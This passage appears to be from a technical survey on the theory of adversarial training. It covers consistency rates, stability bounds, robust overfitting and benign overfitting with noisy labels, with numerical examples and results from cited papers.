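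The stopping rule requires B, and therefore R, which the learner doesn't know. Li and Telgarsky suggest choosing the iterate with a validation set instead. Alternatively, the assumed R can grow slowly with n, but the width term vanishes only if R grows more slowly than n^(1/48), which is just 1.33 at a million examples.

### A million examples

At n = 1,000,000, the second corollary prescribes s = 0.1, a step size of 10, a million steps and 1,000 hidden units. Take R = 1, so that B = 10, and r = 0.1, and set d and every constant and logarithm to 1. The theorem and the reference network then contribute these errors:

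| Source of error | Term | Rate in n | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite training | B²/(αK) | n^(−5/6) | 0.00001 |
| Finite data | sB(d + √(rm))/√n | n^(−1/4) | 0.011 |
| Random starting score | sd | n^(−1/6) | 0.10 |
| Sampling the reference's units | R√d/m^(1/4) | n^(−1/8) | 0.18 |
| Units that switch | sB^(4/3) d^(1/3)/m^(1/6) | n^(−1/36) | 0.68 |

The last term alone is about as large as the robust loss of a classifier that outputs zero everywhere, which is 0.693. Halving the term takes 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, times as much data, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 10³⁶ examples. With the constants from the proof, the width terms add up to more than 1,000.

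This is because these settings barely keep the weights near initialisation. The weights can move a total distance of 20, or about 0.63 per hidden unit if every unit's weights move equally far, which is enough to switch up to 47% of the units on or off for a given input.

This is a calculation from the theorem and doesn't measure how well such networks perform. The settings were chosen to prove convergence rather than to make it fast. The scaling in the first corollary is much better. For the same million examples, it gives s = 0.2 and about 390,000 hidden units, which reduces the width term to 0.2, and that term then shrinks like n^(−1/10). But the threshold theorem guarantees an excess robust error of at most 10% only if the excess loss is below 0.0067, which would take about 6 × 10²⁰ examples.

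### Networks that stay too close to their starting weights

The proof uses a small output scale, and robustness can fail at s = 1. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) considers every network at this larger scale in which each hidden unit's weights stay within C/√m of their starting values, for a constant C. For data on the unit sphere, with high probability over the starting weights, all of these networks have a robust error of at least 90% at an ℓ2 radius of about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, whether or not training used an attack.

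The random starting network causes this, for the same reason that a single gradient step changes the classification in Daniely and Mehalel's random convolutional networks. The gradient of its score with respect to the input has length about √(d/2), or 39 for a 3,072-pixel image, and training moves the weights too little to cancel it.

The theorem requires a width between d^2.4 and a constant times exp(d^0.24). If that constant is 1, no width qualifies until the input has about 3 million coordinates. The experiments of Wang and colleagues are better evidence for realistic sizes. In them, robust accuracy dropped sharply at a radius of around 1/√d and improved when the weights were allowed to move further.

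The result of Wang and colleagues does not seem to refute the assumption of Gao and colleagues that a robust classifier exists in this regime, though Wang and colleagues suggest it may. Gao and colleagues start their two-layer network with paired units that cancel exactly, so its starting score and gradient are zero everywhere and the steep random slope never arises. The result also does not conflict with Li and Telgarsky, because they let the weights move further as s shrinks.

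### The best possible rate in regression

For regression, there is a much sharper result. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, study networks so wide that training is equivalent to regression with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The responses are f*(X) plus noise, and f* has roughly β derivatives of limited size. The adversarial risk is the expected value of the largest squared difference between the prediction at x′ and f*(X), over all x′ within ℓ2 distance r of X. The lowest worst-case risk that any method can achieve is, up to constants,

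r^(2 min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β + d)).

The second term is the usual rate without an attacker. The first would remain even if f* were known exactly, because f* changes within the ball.

Wide networks trained by gradient descent with infinitesimal steps achieve this rate if β > d/2 and training stops at time n^((d+1)/(2β+d)). For d = 10, β = 5.5 and a million examples, the stopping time is about 1,400 and the second term is 0.0007. The first term, which comes from the attack, is 0.01 at r = 0.1, so it makes up most of the bound beyond about 6,600 examples.

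Training here uses ordinary least squares on unperturbed inputs. Adversarial training could therefore improve the constants in this setting but not the rate. The smoothness condition is severe, since 3,072-pixel images would require more than 1,536 derivatives. Hou and colleagues also assume that the noise is independent of the input, which generally excludes labels of ±1, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to classification.

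Without early stopping, the same networks lose their robustness because unlimited training makes them fit every noisy training response exactly. A ball of radius r around a new input contains about nr^d training inputs, up to a constant, and the attacker can move to the one with the largest noise. For Gaussian noise, Hou and colleagues prove that the risk is at least a constant times log(nr^d), which grows without limit as n increases at a fixed radius. In two dimensions, with a million evenly spread examples and r = 0.1, the attacker can reach about 31,000 training inputs, and the largest noise among them is typically more than four standard deviations.

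The lower bound already applies when the training time exceeds n^(1+6/d). In ten dimensions with a million examples, that threshold is 4 billion, compared with a stopping time of 1,400. At r = 0.1, the bound is also uninformative in this case, because nr^d exceeds 1 only with more than ten billion examples. In the paper's experiments on synthetic data and a small diabetes dataset, however, the adversarial risk fell and then rose as training continued, including in five and ten dimensions.

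Adversarial training doesn't necessarily prevent this. Fu and Wang (2023) find in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* that, for wide networks with squared loss, long adversarial training ends at the same network as training without an attack. In their linearised model, the attack multiplies the prediction error on each training example by a fixed factor before the weights are updated. This changes how quickly the network fits each example, but the factors have no effect once all the errors reach zero.

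Fu and Wang's conclusion depends on how they model the attacker. They replace the ball of radius r with a search whose speed is proportional to the current prediction error, so the perturbations vanish as the network fits the data. An attacker with a fixed radius would keep perturbing the inputs, and a network that fits every clean example exactly could still have a large robust training loss. Their explanation of robust overfitting is therefore less convincing for the usual form of adversarial training.

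## Stability bounds and the cost of training longer

Robust overfitting also happens in the finite networks that people train in practice. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained image classifiers against PGD and recorded the robust error on test images throughout training. On CIFAR-10, this error reached its lowest point soon after the first scheduled cut in the step size. It then rose by eight percentage points, while the robust training loss kept falling. The other datasets behaved similarly:

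| Dataset | Attack | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Picking the lowest error on the test images slightly understates the true error, but with 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images the standard error is only half a point. Smoother step-size schedules still led to overfitting. Early stopping did at least as well as any other single remedy except adding unlabelled data, which sometimes did better. With early stopping, plain adversarial training also matched TRADES, a newer method that balances clean and robust error and had seemed much better.

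In 2026, Lee and Chung still describe this overfitting as a central failure mode that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve. It is worse at larger radii and fairly mild at 2/255, according to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025).

### Swapping one training example

Complexity bounds cover every classifier in a class, so they are the same whether or not a run stops early. Stability bounds depend on the training procedure instead. Training is stable if replacing one of the n training examples with a fresh example z′ and training again in the same way gives weights w′ close to the original weights w.

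Stability limits the sampling gap by a symmetry argument. The first run never saw z′, so the expected robust loss of w on z′ is its expected population loss. The second run did train on z′, so the expected robust loss of w′ on z′ is the same as the expected training loss. The expected sampling gap is therefore the expected difference between the losses of w and w′ on a single example. If changing the weights changes the robust loss by at most L times as much, then

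expected sampling gap ≤ L × E‖w − w′‖₂.

Bousquet and Elisseeff developed bounds of this kind in 2002, and Hardt, Recht and Singer applied them to gradient descent in 2016. Suppose there is no attacker, the loss is convex, and its gradient changes by at most β times the change in the weights. With a step size α ≤ 1/β, a gradient step on the same data never moves two weight vectors further apart. The swapped example makes up only 1/n of the average loss, so it adds at most 2Lα/n to the distance between them per step. After K steps the sampling gap is at most 2L²αK/n, which is small if n is large compared with αK.

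### What the maximum does to the gradient

The worst perturbation can change abruptly when the weights change slightly, and the gradient of the robust loss then jumps. Take a one-dimensional classifier with score wx, a training example at x = 0, and r = 0.5. The worst-case score is −0.5|w|, so the robust logistic loss has a slope of about 0.25 just above w = 0 and −0.25 just below it. If two runs have weights of 0.001 and −0.001, one gradient step with step size 0.1 takes them to about −0.024 and 0.024. The distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.048, although both runs used the same example.

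Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, bound the resulting distance for convex losses by a constant times

Lα√K + LαK/n.

The first term is new and doesn't shrink with n. They also construct a smooth clean loss for which full-batch adversarial training separates the weights at this rate until the distance between them reaches a constant.

This bound is the same at every radius, even one so small that adversarial training is almost ordinary training. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, therefore measure the jump itself. Two perturbed versions of one input are at most 2r apart. If moving the input changes the weight gradient by at most M times the distance moved, the jump is at most J = 2Mr. They show that each step then adds at most αJ to the distance between the runs, so

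sampling gap ≤ LJαK + 2L²αK/n.

The first term is now proportional to r, but it grows with K instead of √K. The lower bound in the same paper grows only with √K, which leaves a gap between the two.

A more careful use of their own lemma closes the gap. Let u be the length of the difference between the gradients at w and w′. For u > J, the lemma states that the inner product of this difference with w − w′ is at least (u − J)²/β. Expanding the squared distance after one step then shows that it grows by at most 2α²J². Squared distances add up, so the distance itself grows like √K, and

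sampling gap ≤ LJα√(2K) + 2L²αK/n.

This version depends on the radius, like the bound of Xiao and colleagues, and has the slower growth in Xing and colleagues' bound.

### The best number of steps

For convex losses, Xiao and colleagues bound the optimisation gap by D²/(αK) + L²α, where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. Suppose L = D = M = 1, r = 0.005, α = 0.01 and n = 50,000, so that J = 0.01. The two gaps then have these bounds:

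| Steps K | Optimisation gap | Sampling gap, growing with K | Sampling gap, growing with √K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 1.0 | 0.018 |
| 100,000 | 0.011 | 10 | 0.085 |

With the sampling bound of Xiao and colleagues, the best stopping time is

K = D/(α√(LJ + 2L²/n)),

or about 1,000 steps, and the two gaps add up to 0.21. The sharper bound moves the best time to about 9,400 steps and lowers the total to 0.038. Without an attacker it would be about 16,000 steps and 0.023. Nobody knows D, L or M for a real network, so in practice one would choose K with a validation set. (In Li and Telgarsky's consistency theorem, early stopping had a different job, which was to keep the weights near their starting values.)

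The difference between K and √K also matters in principle. Smaller steps remove the extra term if it grows with α√K, but no step size helps if it grows with αK, and the total in this example then stays above 0.2 even with unlimited data. Xing and colleagues point out that K = n² steps of size n^(−3/2) reduce both gaps to order 1/√n, the best possible rate. They call this choice impractical. For 50,000 examples, it requires 2.5 billion steps of size 0.00000009.

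They suggest adding a little random noise to the weights and inputs at each step instead, so that training rarely lands on a kink. For linear models with Gaussian inputs, they prove that this shrinks the extra term.

Averaging the weights over the whole run is another option. Xiao and colleagues show that it halves their bound on the sampling gap and leaves the optimisation bound unchanged.

### Two-layer networks without separable data

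The convex theory doesn't cover neural networks, but a wide enough network is almost convex in its weights. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Arora, 2024) uses this fact for networks with one hidden layer of m units, fixed output weights of ±1/√m and the logistic loss. The activation's slope is at most 1 and changes at a rate of at most H. All inputs, perturbed or not, have length at most C. The theorem makes no other assumption about the data or the attacker, and it allows any starting weights that don't depend on the training examples.

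Adding HC²‖W‖²/(2√m) to the robust training loss makes it convex. Each gradient step can therefore stretch the distance between two runs by a factor of only about 1 + αHC²/√m, on top of the growth in the convex case. Over K steps this stretching stays bounded if

m ≥ H²C⁴α²(K + 1)²,

which one can also read as a limit on K for a given width. If the attack misses at most b of the loss on each example, the distance between the runs is then at most a constant times

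Cα√K + CαK/n + √(bαK).

The first two terms match Xing and colleagues' convex bound, and the third is the price of an inexact attack.

The weights can travel a distance of up to CαK, and the width condition allows that distance to be as large as √m/(HC). Each hidden unit can thus move by about 1/(HC) on average, however wide the network is, so this isn't the near-initialisation regime.

With a step size of order 1/(C²√K), at most about n² steps and a width of order K, some iterate has an expected robust loss of at most

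1.1 L(V) + O( (C²‖V − W₀‖² + 1)/√K )

for any reference network V, where W₀ holds the starting weights. The attack gap b must also be below about 1/√K.

The constants in the proof are small enough to give usable numbers in favourable cases. Take C = 1, the smoothed ReLU log(1 + e^z), for which H = 1/4, an exact attack and n = 50,000. With K = n² and about 8,000 hidden units, the bound comes to

1.1 L(V) + 0.006 ‖V − W₀‖².

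If a pre-trained starting network has a neighbour at distance 1 with a robust loss of 0.1, the robust error is at most about 17%. But if training starts from scores near zero and moving the weights a distance of 1 raises the worst-case scores by only 0.2, V has to be about 11 away to reach the same loss, and the bound is above 100%. The main obstacle in both cases is the number of steps, because this calculation requires 2.5 billion, each with an almost perfect attack on all 50,000 examples.

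The theorem doesn't show that a good V exists near the starting weights. With ordinary random initialization, there may be none very close, as Wang, Mianjy and colleagues found for ReLU networks.

### Smoothing the robust loss

Another way to remove the jump is to replace the robust training loss by its Moreau envelope,

E(W) = min over U of [ L_n(U) + ‖U − W‖²/(2μ) ].

The envelope has the same minimisers as L_n, but no kinks if μ is small enough. In the one-dimensional example, with μ = 0.2, its slope at w = 0.001 is only 0.005. A step of size 0.1 takes the two runs to 0.0005 and −0.0005, so they move closer together.

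The gradient of the envelope is (W − U)/μ, where U is the inner minimiser. For a convex loss, swapping one training example moves U by at most 2Lμ/n, which changes the gradient by at most 2L/n. The sampling gap is therefore at most 2L²αK/n, the same bound as for training without an attacker.

This doesn't improve the final guarantee, though. For two-layer networks, Zhang and colleagues remove the α√K term from the stability bound but get the same 1/√K rate and the same limit of about n² steps. The envelope only approximates the robust loss, with an error of order μ, and α can't exceed μ. Each step also requires solving a minimisation problem that itself includes an attack.

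Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, give an algorithm that keeps two sets of weights and does not solve the inner problem from scratch. It takes several stochastic gradient steps on the fast weights, with a penalty for moving away from the slow ones, and then moves the slow weights part of the way towards the fast ones. For convex losses it needs about n² gradient steps to reach the best possible rate, the same order as plain training with tiny steps. For losses that become convex after adding a large enough quadratic, the sampling gap is of order K^q/n for some q < 1, provided the step size shrinks like 1/k and the inner problem is solved accurately enough.

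In experiments on CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was:

| Training loss | Plain | Smoothed | Plain, extra data | Smoothed, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard robust loss | 50.8% | 51.7% | 58.4% | 59.1% |
| TRADES | 51.9% | 55.2% | 59.5% | 62.8% |

Smoothing also stopped the late fall in robust test accuracy. But ordinary weight averaging, which has no such stability guarantee, gives comparable accuracy. The algorithm becomes weight averaging as the penalty goes to zero, so the benefit may come mostly from the averaging. Extra data adds about 7.5 points with or without smoothing, far more than switching from the standard loss to smoothing does.

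### Blaming the attack

Later work extends these bounds to other ways of training. Ding and colleagues (2025), in *How Does the Smoothness Approximation Method Facilitate Generalization for Federated Adversarial Learning?*, study smoothing when the data are spread over many devices. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) replaces worst-case stability with a version that depends on the data distribution, but its bound still has a term that doesn't vanish as n grows.

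In *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, Tian and Mao (2025) trace the problem to PGD. The usual ℓ∞ version moves each pixel by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, so a tiny change in the weights can flip the direction. They measure this sensitivity by the attack's expansiveness, q, the largest ratio of the change in the perturbed input to the change in the weights. If q is bounded for the attack used in evaluation, their bound on the sampling gap shrinks like 1/n for a fixed number of steps.

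However, the bound grows exponentially with K. For nonconvex losses, it contains the sum of (2 + cq)^k over all steps k, where c depends on the loss. Even with q = 0, n = 50,000 and every other constant set to 1, the bound exceeds 1 after about 14 steps.

Their experiments are more informative. They replaced the sign function with tanh(γz), which is smoother for small γ. On CIFAR-10, training with γ = 100,000 produced the usual late rise in test error, while training with γ = 10 didn't. But the smoother attack is weaker, and networks trained on it remained vulnerable to ordinary PGD even on their training images, so part of the narrower gap between training and test error comes from higher training error. The result also fits poorly with the bounds of Xing and colleagues and of Xiao and colleagues, which both get worse when the attack is less exact.

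### Do the bounds explain robust overfitting?

These bounds mostly allow test error to rise with longer training but don't show that it does. An upper bound can rise with K while test error falls, and the bound for training without an attacker also rises with K. Tian and Mao concede that upper bounds "may be inadequate to explain poor generalization", though they think their experiments support theirs. The lower bounds of Xing and colleagues and of Xiao and colleagues don't settle the matter, because they concern the distance between weights on specially constructed problems, and two distant weight vectors can have the same robust loss.

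The dependence on the radius is the best evidence for the stability explanation. When Xiao and colleagues trained networks with a fixed step size at radii from 2/255 to 10/255, robust test accuracy fell faster at the larger radii, as their bound suggests.

The bounds fit the timing of overfitting much less well. In the usual schedule, the step size is 0.1 for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. The convex bound of Xiao and colleagues is proportional to the sum of all the step sizes, and about 95% of that sum comes before the step size is first cut. Most of the overfitting occurs after that cut, when the bound rises by less than 6%. The attack term in the sharper bound rises by only about 0.25% over the same period.

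Nor does the extra term always correspond to a real loss of accuracy. Xiao and colleagues read it as suggesting that the robust test error grows with K even when n is infinite. But if every step uses a fresh example, Zhang and colleagues prove that some iterate has an expected robust loss of at most

L(V) + ‖V − W₀‖²/(α(K + 1)) + C²α/2 + b.

No term in this bound grows with K, although the width must still increase with αK. So the harm must come from reusing examples, and a term that doesn't depend on n can't show how much harm to expect.

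Other explanations focus on what the network learns from those repeated examples, such as the memorised noise that Lee and Chung blame. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists stability as one of several accounts, alongside limits on what networks can represent. Fitting the training set closely isn't always harmful. Wang, Zhang and Arora prove that, under some assumptions about the data, adversarially trained networks can fit noisy labels and still resist attacks on new inputs.

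## Networks that fit noisy labels exactly

Statisticians call overfitting benign when a classifier fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and its error rate on new inputs is still close to the lowest possible. Adversarial training makes benign overfitting harder, because fitting a wrong label robustly means predicting that label everywhere within distance r of the input.

Complexity bounds are little help when a network fits noisy labels exactly. If labels flip at random with probability 10%, no classifier can get below 10% test error, so zero training error means a gap of at least 10 percentage points between training and test error. Proofs that test error ends up near 10% have to track how the weights change during training.

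### One direction per wrong label

The main positive results use the two-class mixture from the Gaussian bounds, but with a share η of the labels wrong. The input is the true label times μ, plus noise with d independent, light-tailed coordinates.

In a setting with standard Gaussian noise, d = 10,000, ‖μ‖₂ = 8 and an ℓ2 attack of radius r = 1, suppose 10 of the 100 training examples have wrong labels. The first gradient step from zero weights makes w proportional to Σ y_i x_i. The score this sum gives a mislabelled training example has two main parts. The example's product with itself adds about 10,064 in favour of the wrong label. The other 99 examples contain a net 81 copies of μ, which add 81 × 64 = 5,184 in favour of the true label. The total favours the wrong label by about 4,900, give or take 1,200, and the attacker can remove only r‖w‖₂, or about 1,190. With a probability of about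 99%, a single step robustly fits all ten wrong labels.

A new example's score includes no product of the example with itself. Its noise is nearly perpendicular to the noise in each training example, so the products of these noise terms are small and mostly cancel. The 80 net copies of μ give the true label a lead of 5,120, again give or take about 1,200. After the attack, the true label still leads 99.95% of the time. The robust error is therefore about 10%, nearly all of it from new examples whose labels are wrong.

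So w can fit each wrong label using a direction that new examples hardly share. This requires d to be well above n‖μ‖₂². At d = 1,000, an example's inner product with itself would be only about 1,064, too small to outweigh the other examples.

Later steps might still go wrong, because examples with a higher loss have more influence on the weights. The proofs below show that the influences of any two training examples stay within a constant factor of each other throughout training, so a small minority of wrong labels never outweighs the correct ones.

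### Linear classifiers

Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, proved the first theorem of this kind for adversarial training, using the exponential loss. For a large enough constant C and a failure probability τ, they assume that

- d ≥ C max( n‖μ‖₂², n² log(n/τ) )
- n ≥ C log(1/τ) and η ≤ 1/C
- ‖μ‖₂² ≥ C max( log(n/τ), r‖μ‖_q )
- r is below a constant and below the largest margin on the training set.

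For an ℓ2 attack and a large enough number of steps K, the robust error is then at most

η + exp( −c₁ [ (‖μ‖₂² − 4r‖μ‖₂)/((c₂ + r)√d) − c₃‖μ‖₂ log n/log K − r ]² ),

provided the square bracket is positive. For ℓp attacks with p > 2, the final r becomes r d^(1/2 − 1/p), the usual dimension penalty.

The condition on d is restrictive. With C = 1 and τ = 1%, it allows at most 20 training examples for 3,072-pixel images. The training term also shrinks slowly. For n = 50, ‖μ‖₂ = 5 and c₃ = 1, it takes 312 million steps to fall below 1.

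In their experiments, Chen and colleagues trained on 50 Gaussian examples with 10% wrong labels and needed only 1,000 steps to reach zero training error in every setting. When ‖μ‖₂ grew like d^0.3 or d^0.4, the robust error fell steadily towards 10% as d increased. When ‖μ‖₂ grew like d^0.2, the error fell at first and then rose. The theory predicts a change at d^(1/4), where ‖μ‖₂²/√d stops growing.

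### Two-layer networks

Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (*Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, 2022) proved that two-layer networks can overfit benignly when there is no attacker. Wang, Zhang and Arora (*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, 2024) extended this to ℓ2 attacks. They object that Chen and colleagues never show that the robust training error is small. This gap is easy to fill, because Chen and colleagues assume that the attack radius r is below the training margin, and adversarial training on separable data then drives the robust loss to zero.

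The network has m hidden units and fixed output weights of ±1/√m. The hidden weights start in cancelling pairs, as in the analysis by Gao and colleagues, and are initially so small that the first training step outweighs them, which takes training out of the near-initialisation regime. The noise must be strongly log-concave, which roughly means its tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. Which labels are wrong may depend on the inputs, as long as the fraction of wrong labels is at most a small constant.

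For ReLU networks the other main conditions are

- d ≥ C max( n‖μ‖₂², n²(log(n/τ) + r²) )
- ‖μ‖₂² ≥ C max( √(d/n) log(md/(nτ)), log(n/τ) )
- m ≥ C log(n/τ) and n ≥ C log(m/τ)
- step size α ≤ 1/(Cd²) and r ≤ ‖μ‖₂.

After about 1/(α‖μ‖₂²ε²) steps, the robust training loss is at most ε and the network robustly fits every training label. With d = 10,000, ‖μ‖₂ = 8, ε = 0.1 and the constants set to 1, this takes about 160 million steps. Each step uses the exact worst perturbation, so the theorem assumes that the attack gap is zero.

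The error without an attack is at most η + 2 exp(−c n‖μ‖₂⁴/d). The robust error is at most

η + 2 exp( −c [ ‖μ‖₂²√n/(C√d) − r ]² ),

as long as r is no larger than the first term in the bracket. The factor √n is an improvement on the linear theorem, in which more data doesn't help. In the example with 100 training examples, ‖μ‖₂²/√d is 0.64, which is already less than r = 1, so the linear bound gives nothing. Multiplying by √n raises the term to 6.4.

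The training guarantee holds for radii up to ‖μ‖₂, where the attacker can make the two classes coincide. A network can therefore have perfect robust accuracy on its training set even when no classifier can do better than guessing on new data under attack.

Wang and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 hidden units on 100 examples with 10% wrong labels, using PGD with r = 0.1‖μ‖₂. All reached 100% robust training accuracy. At d = 1,000 and large enough ‖μ‖₂, the robust test error settled at about 10%. The largest dimension at which networks stayed robust grew like ‖μ‖₂², as the bound predicts when r is a fixed fraction of ‖μ‖₂.

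Existing theory covers little beyond this kind of data. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) notes that, even for linear classifiers without an attacker, earlier results with noisy labels covered only weak signals and noise of nearly equal size in every direction.

### A transformer without wrong labels

In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) study a simplified transformer with one attention layer. Each input consists of M patches. The first patch contains one of two perpendicular signals of length ‖μ‖₂, depending on the class, and the others contain only Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The attacker can move every patch by an ℓ2 distance of r.

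If r is below about ‖μ‖₂/log h, where h is the width of the attention layer, the network learns to attend to the signal. At larger radii the attack cancels this learning, attention stays uniform, and the network behaves like a linear classifier. It then needs about M times as many steps and a stronger signal. In both cases the robust training loss goes to zero and the robust error is at most

exp( −c(‖μ‖₂ − r)²/σ² ).

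This can't hold for every r up to ‖μ‖₂. The two signals are 1.41‖μ‖₂ apart, so an attacker with r = 0.71‖μ‖₂ can move both to their midpoint and force an error of 50%.

The data model also has no wrong labels. The network overfits in the sense that it fits noise patches, so the theorem doesn't show that a transformer can fit wrong labels and stay robust. Like the earlier results, the theorem requires d to be much larger than n². In the experiments on synthetic data, Zhang and colleagues used at most 22 training examples.

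### When wrong labels cover the population

The opposing results start from the observation that if a classifier fits a mislabelled training input, an attacker can fool it on any input of the same true class within distance r by moving that input onto the mislabelled one.

Suppose all true labels are +1, inputs are spread evenly over a unit cube, and 5% of 1,000 training labels are wrong. A classifier that predicts −1 at those 50 points and +1 everywhere else fits the training set and has no error against the true labels on new, unattacked inputs. The table gives the expected share of new inputs within a given ℓ∞ distance of a mislabeled training point, ignoring the edges of the cube.

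| Dimension | Within 0.01 | Within 0.1 | Within 0.2 | Within 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 2% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 0.0005% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 3,072 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In two dimensions, an attack of radius 0.1 defeats this classifier on 86% of inputs. A robust fit would be worse, because it surrounds each mislabeled example with a wrongly classified ball of radius r. Inputs within r of the example are then misclassified without an attack, and inputs within 2r are vulnerable to one. In two dimensions at r = 0.1, a robust fit is impossible, because each mislabeled example has about 160 other examples within 2r, nearly all with the opposite label. In 3,072 dimensions, the balls are so far apart that they contain almost none of the population.

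Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, turned the observation into a theorem. Suppose k balls of radius r/2 together hold a share c₁ of the data, each ball holds at least c₂/k, and all inputs in a ball have the same true label. Once

n ≥ (k/(ηc₂)) log(k/τ),

every ball probably contains a wrong label, and any classifier that fits the training set has a robust error of at least c₁.

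Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the assumptions about the individual balls. If N balls of radius r/2 cover a region of probability P, then (8N/(Pη)) log(2N/τ) examples are enough to force a robust error of at least P/4. N is usually enormous, and for MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2 they give the required sample size as 10^784. The figure should be nearer 10^548, because a ball of radius 0.1 is 0.2 wide and 5^784 of them cover the unit cube, but that is still far too many examples to collect.

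No theorem covering all classifiers and all data can do much better. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, Paleka and Sanyal construct classifiers that fit 1.01^d noisy labels, with a robust error that goes to zero as d grows. At d = 3,072, that is about 19 trillion examples. But their classifiers change their prediction only in tiny regions around the mislabeled examples, and a trained network may change its prediction over much larger regions. They conjecture that for networks with one hidden layer, a number of examples polynomial in the width and dimension is enough to force a constant robust error. Wang and colleagues' theorem doesn't refute this, because it allows only about √d examples.

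### Fitted noise and long weight vectors

High dimension alone doesn't make overfitting safe. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, study linear regression with far more coordinates than examples, where training finds the shortest weight vector that fits every response exactly.

Suppose the response equals one coordinate of variance 1, plus noise of variance 0.1. A million other coordinates are irrelevant, and their variances add up to 1. With 1,000 examples, the fitted weights absorb each example's noise along that example's own irrelevant part, as in the mixture. But here that part has a length of only about 1, so the weights must be large, with a squared length of about 1,000 × 0.1 = 100. The squared error is about 0.0002 without an attack, and an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.1 raises it to at least 0.1² × 100 = 1. The same attack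 would add only 0.01 to the error of the true weights.

In the mixture example, the noise in each input has a length of about 100. If we scale w so that training scores are about 1, w has a length of 0.12, so an attack of radius 1 lowers a score by only 0.12. A new example's score is about 0.51, which would be a poor estimate in regression but still has the right sign.

Hao and Zhang prove in general that the error without an attack can go to zero while the error under attacks of any fixed radius goes to infinity. This happens when the noise variance is large compared with the total variance of the weak coordinates divided by n. They extend the result to wide networks in the near-initialisation regime. In another regression setting, Peng and Yang (2026) prove in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* that every estimator that fits noisy responses exactly is suboptimal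 under attack.

A ridge penalty can help, because it stops the weights from fitting the noise completely. In the example, a penalty of 0.03 raises the error without an attack to about 0.001 and lowers the error under attack to about 0.017. Hao and Zhang show that for some data whose variances and true weights decay more slowly, any ridge penalty that keeps the error under attack bounded makes the error without an attack arbitrarily many times larger than it would be with no penalty. This result is weaker than the claim in their summary that the two errors can't both be small, because the error without an attack can be many times larger and still go to zero.

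### Between the two kinds of theorem

The positive and negative theorems don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions. The positive theorems, from Chen and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues, assume few examples in very many dimensions and a radius r much smaller than the distance between inputs (in the mixture example, r is 1 and the distance is about 141). The negative theorems, from Sanyal and colleagues and from Paleka and Sanyal, assume enough examples that mislabelled ones lie within r of much of the population. The negative bounds apply to any training method that fits the noise, including adversarial training, whereas the positive results depend on gradient descent from small or zero weights. Hao and Zhang's results concern training without an attack, and depend on how much room the inputs provide for fitting noise.

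Image datasets satisfy neither set of conditions. For 50,000 examples, the positive theorems need tens of billions of dimensions, while the covering bound needs an impossibly large number of examples. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the theory of benign overfitting in networks generally, almost all of which requires the dimension to be far larger than the number of examples.

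Experiments suggest that fitting noisy labels harms robustness on images, though how much depends on which labels are wrong. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks without adversarial examples until they fitted CIFAR-10 labels from human annotators, about 9% of which were wrong. These networks were almost as robust as ones trained on the original labels, but random errors at the same rate reduced robustness more. This is probably because people mislabel unusual images, which lie far from most of the population.

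Adversarial training resists wrong labels only partly. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, or 9,000 images, and found that an adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of them with randomised labels. They read this as evidence that robust training ignores noise, but the network must have fitted about 8,000 of the random labels, roughly 7,000 of them wrong.

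Lee and Chung tested the effect on robust overfitting. They shuffled the labels of the training examples that their network couldn't learn robustly, and adversarial training still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on them. Robust test accuracy followed the same path as with the correct labels, including the late decline. Randomising the labels of the same number of learnable examples did severe damage. Memorising a correct label for a hard example therefore seems about as harmful as memorising a wrong one, which none of these theorems about label noise would predict.
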